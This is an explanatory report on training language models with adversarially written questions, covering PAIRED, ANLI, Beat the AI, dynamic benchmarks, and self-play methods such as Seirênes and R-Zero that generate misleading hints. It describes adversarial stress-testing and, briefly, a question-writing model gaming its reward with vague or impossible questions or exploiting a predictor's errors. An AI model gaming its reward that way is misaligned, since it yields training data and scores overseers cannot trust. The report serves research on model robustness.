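None of these selection methods uses human answers, so they don't show whether a question the model often fails is easy for people. A sensible combination would first keep the questions that, say, 70% of skilled people answer correctly, and then choose the ones the model currently gets right about half the time. This would no longer be AdvScore, but it would use the same human data and keep working after the model overtakes people on average.

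### Rewarding a question writer for the gap

Instead of choosing among existing questions, we could train a second model to write new ones and use AdvScore as its reward. The simplest reward for a question x is the gap between the success rates of people and the model being trained:

R(x) = p_H(x) − p_M(x)

The best-known method with a reward of this form is PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. PAIRED trains three agents together. The adversary builds environments, such as mazes. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to train, and the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same mazes. In each round:

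1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The software calculates the regret, which is the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase the regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

An older approach, minimax training, rewards the adversary for minimizing the protagonist's reward and has no antagonist. This table compares the two approaches using made-up rewards.

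| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret (PAIRED's payment) | Minimax payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In minimax training, the adversary gets the most reward for a maze whose goal is walled off, and the protagonist learns nothing from it. Under PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze because the antagonist fails too. If agents also get more reward for finishing quickly, the adversary's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. As the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

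Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. PAIRED's protagonist solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after minimax training and 0% after training on random layouts. On a harder maze, it succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. The 50 trials for each method came from only five training runs, but the results are still direct evidence that rewarding a gap can improve performance in unfamiliar settings. However, mazes are very different from language questions.

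Regret and the human–model margin have the same form, though neither Dennis and colleagues nor Sung and colleagues compare them. In the margin, skilled people take the antagonist's place and the model takes the protagonist's. An impossible question scores zero because people fail it too, and most questions with a wrong answer key score zero for the same reason.

This protection depends on using people's actual success rates. If the reward is the full AdvScore, with one skill number per group, every question has a negative score once the model's number is higher than people's. The question writer then gets the most reward by bringing the score as close to zero as possible, which it can do with vague, trivial or impossible questions. The reward would therefore encourage the questions that regret is supposed to discourage. PAIRED is less prone to this problem because its antagonist keeps learning,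 while the human skill in AdvScore stays fixed.

Collecting human answers during training would also be very expensive. A question writer that produces 64 questions per update for 500 updates would need answers to 32,000 new questions. At ten human answers per question, that is 320,000 answers, about 174 times as many as Sung and colleagues collected for AdvQA, and none could be reused for the next batch. A model that predicts human success could replace most of the human answers, but the question writer would then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

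Even measuring the model's half of the gap can be too slow. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) is about training models to write valid mathematics, puzzle and programming tasks that a target model solves only some of the time. It separates the quick check that a task is valid from the slow measurement of how often the target model succeeds, and tries to keep that measurement out of the training loop.

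*SPADE* (2026) avoids the need for a stronger antagonist by giving the same model a hint. The task designer's reward is the model's average result with the hint minus its average result without it. In one example, the hint raised the average from 0 to 1, which earns the full reward, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65, which earns 0.35. A task that the model solves both ways is already mastered, and one that it fails both ways is probably too hard, so neither earns much. (A later section covers what this kind of self-play has achieved.)

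Hints are much cheaper than using people, but the gap shows that a task is within the model's reach with some help, not that people find it easy. The gap also depends on how much the hint gives away, and in the example with the full reward, the hint gave away almost the whole solution.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on some validation questions. The dataset's AdvScore could guide this choice. If β_M(t) is the skill of checkpoint t, and the questions' parameters and the humans' skill stay fixed, the rule would be to choose the t that minimizes

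(1/N) Σ_j [σ(γ_j(β_H − θ_j)) − σ(γ_j(β_M(t) − θ_j))] · (1 + κ_j)/(1 + δ_j)

where N is the number of questions. The aim is the lowest score, because a high one means that the questions still defeat the model.

The human term in AdvScore is the same for every checkpoint, so it can't affect which one is chosen. Because γ is positive, the score always falls as β_M(t) rises, so picking the checkpoint with the lowest score means picking the one with the highest estimated skill. With fixed question parameters, that skill depends on the answers only through the sum of γ_j over the questions the checkpoint got right. Choosing by AdvScore is therefore the same as choosing by accuracy with each question weighted by its discrimination, and people's answers affect the choice only because they helped to estimate those weights.

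The weighting could still be useful, since it reduces the influence of vague questions. The organisers could make the choice of checkpoint depend on human performance by scoring each topic separately, finding the topic where each checkpoint trails people most, and choosing the checkpoint with the smallest such gap. That would favour a model that is never far behind people over one that offsets a large deficit in music with a large lead in history.

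With 182 questions, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.7 points, and neighbouring checkpoints will often differ by less than that. The best-scoring checkpoint's measured accuracy will be too high, as with picking the best of several drafts, so the final test needs different questions. *GradAlign* (2026) uses a small validation set to guide its selection of training problems from a large, noisy pool, then measures final performance on a separate held-out test.

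Choosing a checkpoint is the cheapest of the five uses, because the same human answers can be reused for every checkpoint. But it also has the smallest potential benefit, because it doesn't change what any of the saved models have learned.

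## Does training on questions written to fool a model make models more robust?

In experiments published between 2019 and 2022, researchers trained models on questions that people had written to fool a model. These experiments provide the closest evidence on the training proposal for language questions, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not choose or weight questions by AdvScore or by the size of the human advantage. The models, mostly BERT and RoBERTa, are also far smaller than those of 2026.

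### Three rounds of ANLI

ANLI includes a large training set as well as the test set mentioned earlier. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe collecting it in three rounds. In each round, people wrote examples to fool a model, and the researchers then trained a stronger model on them for the next round. This procedure is called dynamic adversarial data collection.

Writers received a passage and one of three labels (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither). They tried to write a statement that fit the label, given the passage, but that the model would misclassify. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in the later ones. Two other people checked each statement the model misclassified, and a third settled disagreements.

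The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. Fewer than a tenth of these were confirmed failures of the model, because Nie and colleagues also kept attempts that didn't fool it. The test sets, however, contain only confirmed failures. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy with and without training on the new data and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that Nie and colleagues added at the same time. Guessing would give about 33%.

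| Training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| The same, plus FEVER and ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on new adversarial examples but barely changes it on ordinary ones. Nie and colleagues emphasize that their training produced the best results yet on SNLI and MNLI, with 92.9% on SNLI against an earlier record of 91.6%. But RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI without any adversarial data, so most of the improvement came from using RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.7% to 85.6% after training on all three rounds of adversarial data.

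More training data of any kind might have helped, so Nie and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size, replacing part of the SNLI and MNLI data with the same number of ANLI examples. RoBERTa gained 25, 18 and 9 percentage points on the three ANLI rounds, and its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by 0.1 points at most. The adversarial examples therefore improved accuracy on ANLI more than the same number of ordinary examples did. ANLI was a poor substitute for all of the ordinary data, though. RoBERTa trained only on ANLI, which is about a sixth of the size of SNLI and MNLI combined, scored 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on MNLI.

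Some test examples came from writers who contributed none of the training data. RoBERTa improved from 31.4% to 49.7% on these examples, compared with 31.1% to 53.7% on the full test set. Most of the gain therefore carried over to new writers, which is one part of adaptability.

It is less clear what the models learned. Nie and colleagues trained another RoBERTa on the same data but showed it only the statements, without the passages. On round 1 it scored 49.7%, far below the full model. On rounds 2 and 3 it scored 46.3% and 42.8%, close to the full model's 48.9% and 44.4%. They conclude that these test sets are extremely difficult. The scores could also mean that much of the improvement on the later rounds came from learning how writers tend to phrase each kind of statement, which a model can do without getting better at comparing a statement with a passage.

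Nie and colleagues also used "stress tests" that target particular weaknesses. Adding ANLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by 4 to 5 points. It made almost no difference to tests of negation, length or spelling errors, and accuracy on word overlap fell by about half a point, although the paper's text lists word overlap among the tests that benefited. A plausible reason for the big gain on numerical reasoning is that many of the fooling statements involved numbers or quantities, including 38% of those an expert labelled from round 1 and 32% from round 2.

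### Beat the AI

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, asked how the strength of the fooled model affects the training data. They used a reading task in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a short passage. Writers came up with questions and highlighted the right answers, and a question went into the dataset if the model's answer didn't overlap enough with the writer's. The writers tried to fool three models, which were BiDAF (a 2017 network that predates BERT), BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, a large set of ordinary questions in the same format.

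The people writing questions to fool each model supplied 10,000 training questions. Bartolo and colleagues compared these with 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages could explain a difference. The next table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over ten training runs. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

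| Trained on questions from | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Writers who fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Writers who fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Writers who fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

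Training on each of the three adversarial datasets improved RoBERTa on all three adversarial test sets. It also raised RoBERTa's score by 12 to 16 points on DROP, a separate dataset of questions that often require counting or arithmetic. DROP's makers also used BiDAF in the loop, so the gain is on a new source of adversarial questions. Natural Questions is the only outside dataset in the table that people wrote without a model in the loop. On Natural Questions, training on the questions that fooled BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score by 4 points, while training on the questions that fooled RoBERTa lowered it by about 1.

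Questions written to fool the weakest model were the most useful training data on nearly every test. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that questions become less like ordinary ones as the model they are written to fool gets stronger, and that a model trained only on the hardest questions may overfit to them. If so, a training method that always targets the newest and strongest model, as a regularly updated AdvScore would, may choose worse training data than one that targets an older model.

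The losses on SQuAD disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD stayed between 86 and 87, while its F1 on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

The starting score of 26.7 came from a retrained RoBERTa, while the one that writers had fooled scored only 5.9 on those questions. Both were trained on the same SQuAD data and differed only in random details, such as the order of the examples, so about 21 points of apparent improvement came from retraining alone. A fair test has to compare the adversarially trained model with a fresh copy trained on ordinary data, as Bartolo and colleagues did.

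The benefits also depended on the model. After training on 10,000 questions of the kind that had fooled it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on other such questions, compared with 15.7 after training on SQuAD, and its F1 on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.9. Unlike BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa had already learned from large amounts of general text. That difference gives some reason to expect current models to learn even more from such questions, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

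### A randomised comparison

Neither ANLI nor Beat the AI fully isolates the effect of trying to fool a model, because different people had written the comparison datasets (SQuAD, MNLI and SNLI) years earlier, under different instructions and pay. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a model of the same generation), and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved.

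The study took seven months and cost about $50,000. The 741 writers worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. They earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, and those in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. In total, they wrote more than 150,000 questions.

Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets for each model in the loop. Suppose two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT. The first set included those two questions, the second included two chosen at random from the same five, and the third included two ordinary questions about the same passage. The random sets let researchers separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. The three BERT sets had about 11,300 questions each, and the three ELECTRA sets had about 14,700 each.

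The table shows RoBERTa's results with the BERT sets, as percentages of answers that exactly matched the key. The first column is the average over the three adversarial test sets from Beat the AI. The last column is the average over 11 other question-answering datasets, on subjects such as news, trivia, biomedicine and school textbooks. "Original data" means the 23,100 ordinary questions used to train the models in the loop.

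| Training data | Adversarial test sets | DROP | 11 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Random questions from the same writers | 33.5 | 38.1 | 43.0 |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Original data only | 26.7 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| Original data + questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| Original data + random questions from the same writers | 37.0 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
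| Original data + ordinary questions | 28.7 | 40.2 | 48.4 |

Training on adversarial questions again helped on adversarial tests, including DROP in RoBERTa's case. On all 11 other datasets, RoBERTa did worse after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones, by 7.3 points on average. BERT itself did better on all 12 outside datasets, including DROP, after training on ordinary questions, and the difference was statistically significant on nine.

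Training only on the questions that had fooled BERT made the results worse. Models trained on random questions from the same writers scored 4.7 points higher on the 11 datasets and about the same on the adversarial tests. This is some evidence against any method that selects training questions because models fail them. Nie and colleagues had found the opposite on ANLI, where training on confirmed failures helped much more than training on unconfirmed examples, but they tested only on confirmed failures.

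There are at least two possible reasons for the damage. First, the questions that fooled the model may be less varied. In Kaushik and colleagues' validation sets, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so questions about dates rarely earned a bonus. The second possible reason is faulty answer keys. Reviewers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and faulty keys tend to be more common among questions that a model fails.

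AdvScore would probably help with the faulty answer keys but not with the narrow range of questions. Human answers would reveal many of the faulty keys, so if those keys caused most of the damage, questions with a high AdvScore should be better training material than questions chosen only because they fooled a model. But if the narrow range caused most of it, selecting by AdvScore could do the same damage, because the score does not reward variety. Kaushik and colleagues did not separate the two causes.

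### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of questions, so their writers could keep exploiting the same weaknesses. With repeated rounds, a model can learn from its mistakes, and writers then have to find new weaknesses. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether repeated rounds eventually produce better training data. They ran 20 rounds, compared with one to three in earlier work.

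They made this affordable by using only ten passages. The passages came from old books and included a life of Michael Faraday, an account of yellow fever experiments and a story about a boy building a squirrel cage. The task was a simpler version of the one in ANLI, with two labels instead of three. Three groups of writers worked in parallel:

- The first group wrote statements without a model.
- The second group tried to fool a RoBERTa-large model that stayed the same throughout.
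- The third group tried to fool a RoBERTa-large model that Wallace and colleagues retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 statements per round and 11,000 in total. At least three other people labelled every statement, and Wallace and colleagues discarded those on which the labellers didn't clearly agree. This left 7,684 ordinary statements, 7,102 aimed at the fixed model and 6,911 aimed at the changing one. As expected, the changing model became harder to fool, while people fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate.

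For the test, experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten passages without a model in the loop. Three of the paper's authors wrote 680 of them, and five other researchers wrote the rest. Wallace and colleagues removed 21 statements because too few people gave them the intended label. Human accuracy on the remaining statements was 93.2%.

The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate at first and still led after four rounds. Its accuracy soon levelled off, though, while the other models kept improving and caught up. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on the fixed adversary's data scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

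Each dynamic statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because people took longer to write and check it. Ten dynamic rounds should therefore be compared with 20 ordinary ones, which cost the same. Wallace and colleagues argue that fewer dynamic statements are still better value, because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off.

The advantage also extended to ALBERT, a model that had played no part in the data collection. Training raised its accuracy from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed adversary's data and 85.8% with the dynamic data. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the dynamic data than with the ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa, so part of the benefit was probably specific to the model that writers had been trying to fool.

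One likely reason for the improvement is that the dynamic statements were more varied and complex. They averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for the ordinary ones, and used more distinct words and word pairs. They also contained fewer shortcuts. A model given only the statements could predict 75.4% of the labels in the ordinary data and 69.7% in the dynamic data. Some of that difference comes from the balance of labels, since always choosing the more common label would be right for about 58.5% of the ordinary data and 54.6% of the dynamic data.

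Training on about 7,000 dynamic statements didn't measurably improve accuracy beyond the ten passages. Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on HANS, which checks whether a model wrongly assumes that one sentence follows from another because they share words, and on the "mismatched" part of MNLI, which contains kinds of text absent from MNLI's training data. The three final models and the model they all started from reached similar accuracy on both tests.

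Perhaps ten passages are too few to teach a general skill. By the end, the models had trained on around 700 statements about each passage, so they could improve on the main test partly by learning facts about Faraday's family or the squirrel cage. Wallace and colleagues hope that using many more passages would make models more generally robust, but their experiment didn't test this.

### Why more rounds may stop helping

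Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, approached the question mathematically. They describe a fixed population of cases and a process with repeated rounds:

1. Developers train a model whose error rate on the current training data is at most ε.
2. Writers find every case in the population that the model gets wrong.
3. The next training set combines the original data and the mistakes of each earlier model, in equal parts.
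4. At the end, the models vote, and the majority decides each answer.

They first assume that a perfect model exists, so an error rate of zero is possible. If training always reached zero error, each model would be right on every case that an earlier model got wrong, and no two models would be wrong on the same case. Three rounds would then be enough, because a majority vote of the three models would always be right.

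Now suppose that training leaves an error of up to ε = 5%, and that the original data represents the population exactly. The first model is wrong about at most 5% of cases. Those cases make up half of the second model's training data. The second model is wrong about at most 5% of that data, so it can be wrong about at most 10% of either half. It therefore repeats at most 10% of the first model's mistakes, or at most 0.5% of all cases.

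The third model is wrong on at most 15% of any third of its training data. It and the first model are therefore both wrong on at most 0.75% of all cases (15% of 5%), and it and the second model are both wrong on at most 1.5% (15% of 10%). The first two models are both wrong on at most 0.5%. The vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 0.5% + 0.75% + 1.5% = 2.75%. In general, if a single model's error rate is ε, the vote's error is at most 11ε². This bound is lower than ε only when ε is below 1/11, or about 9%.

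More rounds may not reduce the error much further, because a model can satisfy the 5% limit and still repeat old mistakes. Suppose every model gets 2.5% of cases wrong, and one in 40 of those mistakes is on a small set of cases that all the models get wrong. The other mistakes differ from model to model. A new model then gets 2.5% of the original data and 2.5% of each earlier model's mistakes wrong, which is well within the limit. But no model learns the shared cases, and a vote among the models can't correct them because every model gets them wrong.

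In this example, the core is 0.06% of all cases, and the models would make no new mistakes after about 40 rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that a similar sequence exists for any number of rounds, with an error of at least ε²/8. Since the guarantee after three rounds is also proportional to ε², they conclude that continuing beyond that has no provable benefit. However, the constants in the two bounds are so different that, at ε = 5%, the error could still fall from 2.75% after three rounds to 0.03% later without contradicting either result. The lower bound also describes a worst case, and Shirali and colleagues state that other sequences of models might reach an arbitrarily small error.

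Wrong labels make the outlook worse, because they accumulate in the training data just as they do in benchmarks built from failures. Shirali and colleagues prove that if randomly labeled cases make up more than ε of the population, they can grow to a substantial share of the data, however small their original share was.

A more complicated design gives a better guarantee. Three ordinary rounds produce three models, and a vote combines their answers. Writers then look for mistakes in the combined answers, and those mistakes go into the starting data for three more rounds. After a third set of rounds, a final vote combines the results of the three earlier votes. The error is at most proportional to ε³. At ε = 5%, ε³ is 20 times smaller than ε², although the actual improvement also depends on the constants. Shirali and colleagues also show that this design can't guarantee an error below ε³/2.

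This method requires training nine models one after another, with new human work between them. Getting the guaranteed accuracy also requires running all nine on every question. Adding another layer of the same kind would take 27 models, which Shirali and colleagues consider impractical.

They also simulated the simpler design, without human participants, on image classification (CIFAR-10) and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. The software gave more weight to examples that the latest small network got wrong, and the researchers removed examples that a base network had misclassified so that a perfect score was possible. The vote's average error never reached zero, and sequences that started badly tended to stay bad. The final error tended to be higher when the early models shared more of the final vote's mistakes, with a correlation of 0.46 for images and 0.68 for SNLI. That fits a shared core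 of errors, but networks this small may fail to learn some cases for other reasons.

### Do the 20 rounds contradict the theory?

Wallace and colleagues found that the dynamic data did better only after many rounds, and Shirali and colleagues proved that progress can stall after three. The two results are compatible, mainly because a round means something different in each. In the theory, writers find every mistake the model makes in the whole population before the next round begins. In each round of the experiment, writers produced 550 statements, of which about 350 passed the checks. After three rounds, the experiment had roughly 1,000 usable statements, or about 100 per passage. Even all 20 rounds may have revealed fewer weaknesses than one round in the theory.

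The experiment's error rates were also far above the theoretical floor. The best RoBERTa model was wrong 15.6% of the time, while the floor of ε²/8 is about 0.6% if we take the 21% error rate with ordinary data as a rough value for ε. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a stall at 15.6%. The upper bound of 11ε² is nearly 50%, which is too high to be informative.

Wallace and colleagues tested one model trained on all the data from its group, while Shirali and colleagues studied a vote among the models from every round. A model retrained on all the data might still forget what it learned earlier, but we can't learn how often from the proofs about voting.

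Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was starting to level off. The slowdown could be an early sign of the kind of stall Shirali and colleagues describe. It could also mean that RoBERTa had learned most of what it could from ten passages, or that the remaining mistakes were too hard for a model of its size to correct.

### New adversarial questions, ordinary questions and new domains

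Training on adversarial questions most clearly helps models answer new adversarial questions. BERT and RoBERTa improved on these in all three studies that tested this, and the benefit often extended to questions that had fooled a different model. For the training proposal, this is evidence that models become more robust against people who write questions in a similar way. The exceptions were BiDAF, which learned almost nothing, and some of Kaushik and colleagues' comparisons with BERT and ELECTRA, where adversarial data had little or no advantage over ordinary data.

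Training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial data seems to protect performance on the kinds of ordinary question in the mixture, but not necessarily on other kinds. This explains most of the apparent conflict between these studies. Nie and colleagues and Bartolo and colleagues found that adding adversarial data did no harm on ordinary questions, though those questions came from SNLI, MNLI and SQuAD, which were all part of the training mixture. Kaushik and colleagues found that adding questions that had fooled BERT to the original data lowered RoBERTa's average on the 11 other datasets by about 5 points. Its accuracy on new questions of the same kind as the original data barely changed (72.6%, compared with 73.5% before).

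The most encouraging results for adaptability involve numerical reasoning. ANLI's writers often used numbers to fool the models, and training on their examples greatly improved RoBERTa on a separate test of numerical reasoning. Kaushik and colleagues found numerical reasoning in 18 of 100 random questions written to fool BERT, compared with 7 of 100 ordinary ones, and RoBERTa did much better on DROP when trained on the questions written to fool BERT. Numerical reasoning can't fully explain the improvement, because questions written to fool ELECTRA also helped on DROP, even though they didn't involve it more often than ordinary ones.

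If these gains came from practicing a skill the models lacked, then what a model learns depends on which weaknesses the question writers target. A set of questions could have a high average AdvScore and still cover only two or three weaknesses. A model trained on them might improve a lot on those weaknesses and stay the same, or get worse, on everything else.

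## What has automated adversarial training shown for current language models?

Since 2025, several groups have replaced human question writers with programs that find hard cases while a model trains on them. In one mathematics study, this raised scores on tests outside the training loop by about four to six points more than ordinary training did. The gains have lasted longer when something outside the model checks the questions or answers. None of these studies used human answers to check whether people found the hard cases easy, so they test only the training half of Sung and colleagues' proposal.

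### Training against misleading hints

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained a language model to solve competition mathematics problems while the same model wrote hints to mislead itself. For each problem, the training works like this:

1. The model attempts the problem eight times without a hint.
2. It writes two plausible but misleading hints.
3. It attempts the problem eight times with each hint.
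4. Software compares every answer with the known correct one.
5. Training reinforces the correct answers, with and without hints, and the hints that lowered the success rate.

The reward for a hint h on a problem q is

R(q, h) = p(q) − p(q, h)

where p(q) is the success rate without the hint and p(q, h) is the success rate with it. If the model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts alone and in two of eight with the hint, the hint earns 0.625. If it solves the problem only once in eight attempts alone, no hint can earn more than 0.125. The reward therefore favours hints that spoil problems the model can already solve. It has the same form as the regret in PAIRED, with the model's own attempts without a hint in place of the antagonist's. SPADE's reward is the reverse, since it measures how much a useful hint helps.

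The problems and their answers come from existing collections, and a hint doesn't change the problem, so the model can't earn a reward by inventing an impossible question or a wrong answer key.

The hints usually start with a correct step, followed by an invalid one. In one problem, the task is to count the numbers below 1,000 that keep their value when you read their digits in base b, where b is one more than the largest digit. Every single-digit number qualifies, and so does every number containing a 9, because b is then 10. The hint was to count only the numbers whose digits are all 2 or less.

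The table shows average accuracy without hints on seven mathematics benchmarks. The middle column shows the best result from ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training budget.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the gains of 7 to 10 points over the starting models, but ordinary training produced roughly half of that. The remaining 3.8 to 5.5 points are the better estimate of what the hints added. Extra practice doesn't seem to explain them, because in a separate 40-hour comparison on identical hardware, Seirênes also beat a version of ordinary training that used 24 attempts per problem instead of eight.

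These tests were outside the training loop, and two of them were contests held in February 2026, after all three models had been released. On one of these, the American contest AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B reached 70.8% with Seirênes and 64.9% with the best ordinary method. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the lead is about two problems. Zhang and colleagues also used the same benchmarks to compare design choices, such as the number of hints, so the tests were less independent of the method's design than of its training data.

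### Do the hints have to keep changing?

Hints written before training, even by a stronger model (Gemini 3 Flash), helped less than hints that changed with the model. Zhang and colleagues counted the training steps on which hints lowered the model's average success rate by more than five percentage points.

| Source of hints | First half of training | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before training | 8.7% | 3.9% |
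| Gemini 3 Flash, before training | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| The model itself, during training | 18.4% | 20.4% |

The model soon learned to ignore the fixed hints, but the changing hints kept exposing weaknesses in it. Wallace and colleagues found something similar with human writers, whose statements made better training data when the model they were trying to fool kept learning.

The trained model also did better on some new kinds of difficulty. Its accuracy on altered versions of competition problems rose from 83.9% to 88.2%. When Gemini 3 Flash added irrelevant material to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model's accuracy fell by 9.4 points before training and 4.9 after. The drop on a science test shrank from 19.0 points to 16.2, but the drop on simple word problems with irrelevant sentences did not shrink (3.0 before and 3.1 after). These results are good evidence of some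 robustness beyond the hints used in training, but the comparison leaves out the models from ordinary training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the hints.

Self-play can collapse after early success, so Zhang and colleagues ran one model for about three times as long as in the main experiment. The model's accuracy on two AIME contests kept improving, and the hints kept lowering its success rate.

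### Would the hints fool people too?

Nobody measured how people respond to the hints. Suppose a hint lowers the model's success rate from 80% to 30%. If it lowers skilled people's rate only from 80% to 75%, it exposes a weakness that people mostly don't share. If it also lowers their rate to 30%, it misleads people as much as the model. Seirênes rewards the hint equally in both cases, but only in the first is the resulting question adversarial in Sung and colleagues' sense.

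The hints transferred to other models. Those written by the trained 4B model lowered GPT-5.1's average accuracy by 3.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 5.2, so they exploit more than a quirk of one model. We can't tell from this whether a person would see through them.

Testing every hint on people would be impractical. With 256 problems per step, two hints per problem and 200 steps, training produces about 100,000 hints. Collecting ten human answers per hint would mean about a million answers. A random sample of 200 hints would need only 2,000, about as many as Sung and colleagues collected for AdvQA. That wouldn't be enough to steer the training, but it would show whether the hints were becoming more likely to fool everyone.

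### Questions without an answer key

Seirênes still needs problems with known answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without them. They started with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. In each round:

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
2. The most common answer becomes the official answer, and p̂ is the share of the Solver's answers that match it.
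3. The Challenger learns to write questions with p̂ close to 50%.
4. It then writes 8,000 new questions, and a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree with the official one.
5. The Solver trains on the questions that remain, with a reward for giving the official answer.

The Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

This is 1 when half of the answers agree, 0.4 when eight of ten do, and 0 when all ten do. It is similar to the selection methods that aim for a 50% success rate, except that p̂ measures agreement instead of correctness.

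That makes R-Zero vulnerable to ambiguous questions. If a Solver answered "What is a capital of Georgia?" with Atlanta five times and Tbilisi five times, p̂ would be 50%. The question would earn the full reward and pass the filter, and the training would then treat one of two defensible answers as wrong. (Huang and colleagues argue that the filter removes ambiguous questions because they produce very little agreement. That should work for a question with many plausible answers, but not for one with two.)

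R-Zero nevertheless improved scores on tests outside its training loop. Qwen3-4B-Base went from 42.6% to 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks and from 26.3% to 31.2% on three tests of general reasoning. The abstract gives a larger gain of 7.54 points for general reasoning, but the *R-Zero* project page shows that this average includes mathematics.

Much of the gain would have come without training the Challenger. With questions from an untrained Challenger, the 4B model's mathematics score rose to 45.0%, a third of the full improvement. The 8B model went from 48.6% to 52.1% with an untrained Challenger and 53.7% with a trained one, so about two thirds of its improvement didn't depend on the Challenger learning to write hard questions. Both were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and almost any practice at solving problems may help such models.

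Removing the repetition penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by 3.3 points, which fits the worry that a set of hard questions can be too narrow. Removing the filter lowered the mathematics score by 1.7 points and the general reasoning score by 4.5, almost to its starting level.

### When the improvement stops

The 4B model improved for three rounds and then got worse, while the accuracy of its official answers fell throughout. Huang and colleagues estimated that accuracy by using Gemini to label the answers.

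| Round | Mathematics score | Official answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | |
| 1 | 48.1% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42% |

In a separate check of the first three rounds, GPT-4o's estimates were higher and fell from 79% to 63%. The Solver's most common answer was wrong more often because the questions were getting harder.

Wrong answers are probably only part of the cause. A model with 0.6 billion parameters got worse after the first round, when 71% of its official answers were still correct. The 4B model was still improving when fewer than half of its official answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that models also lose variety or amplify their own biases when they train only on their own output.

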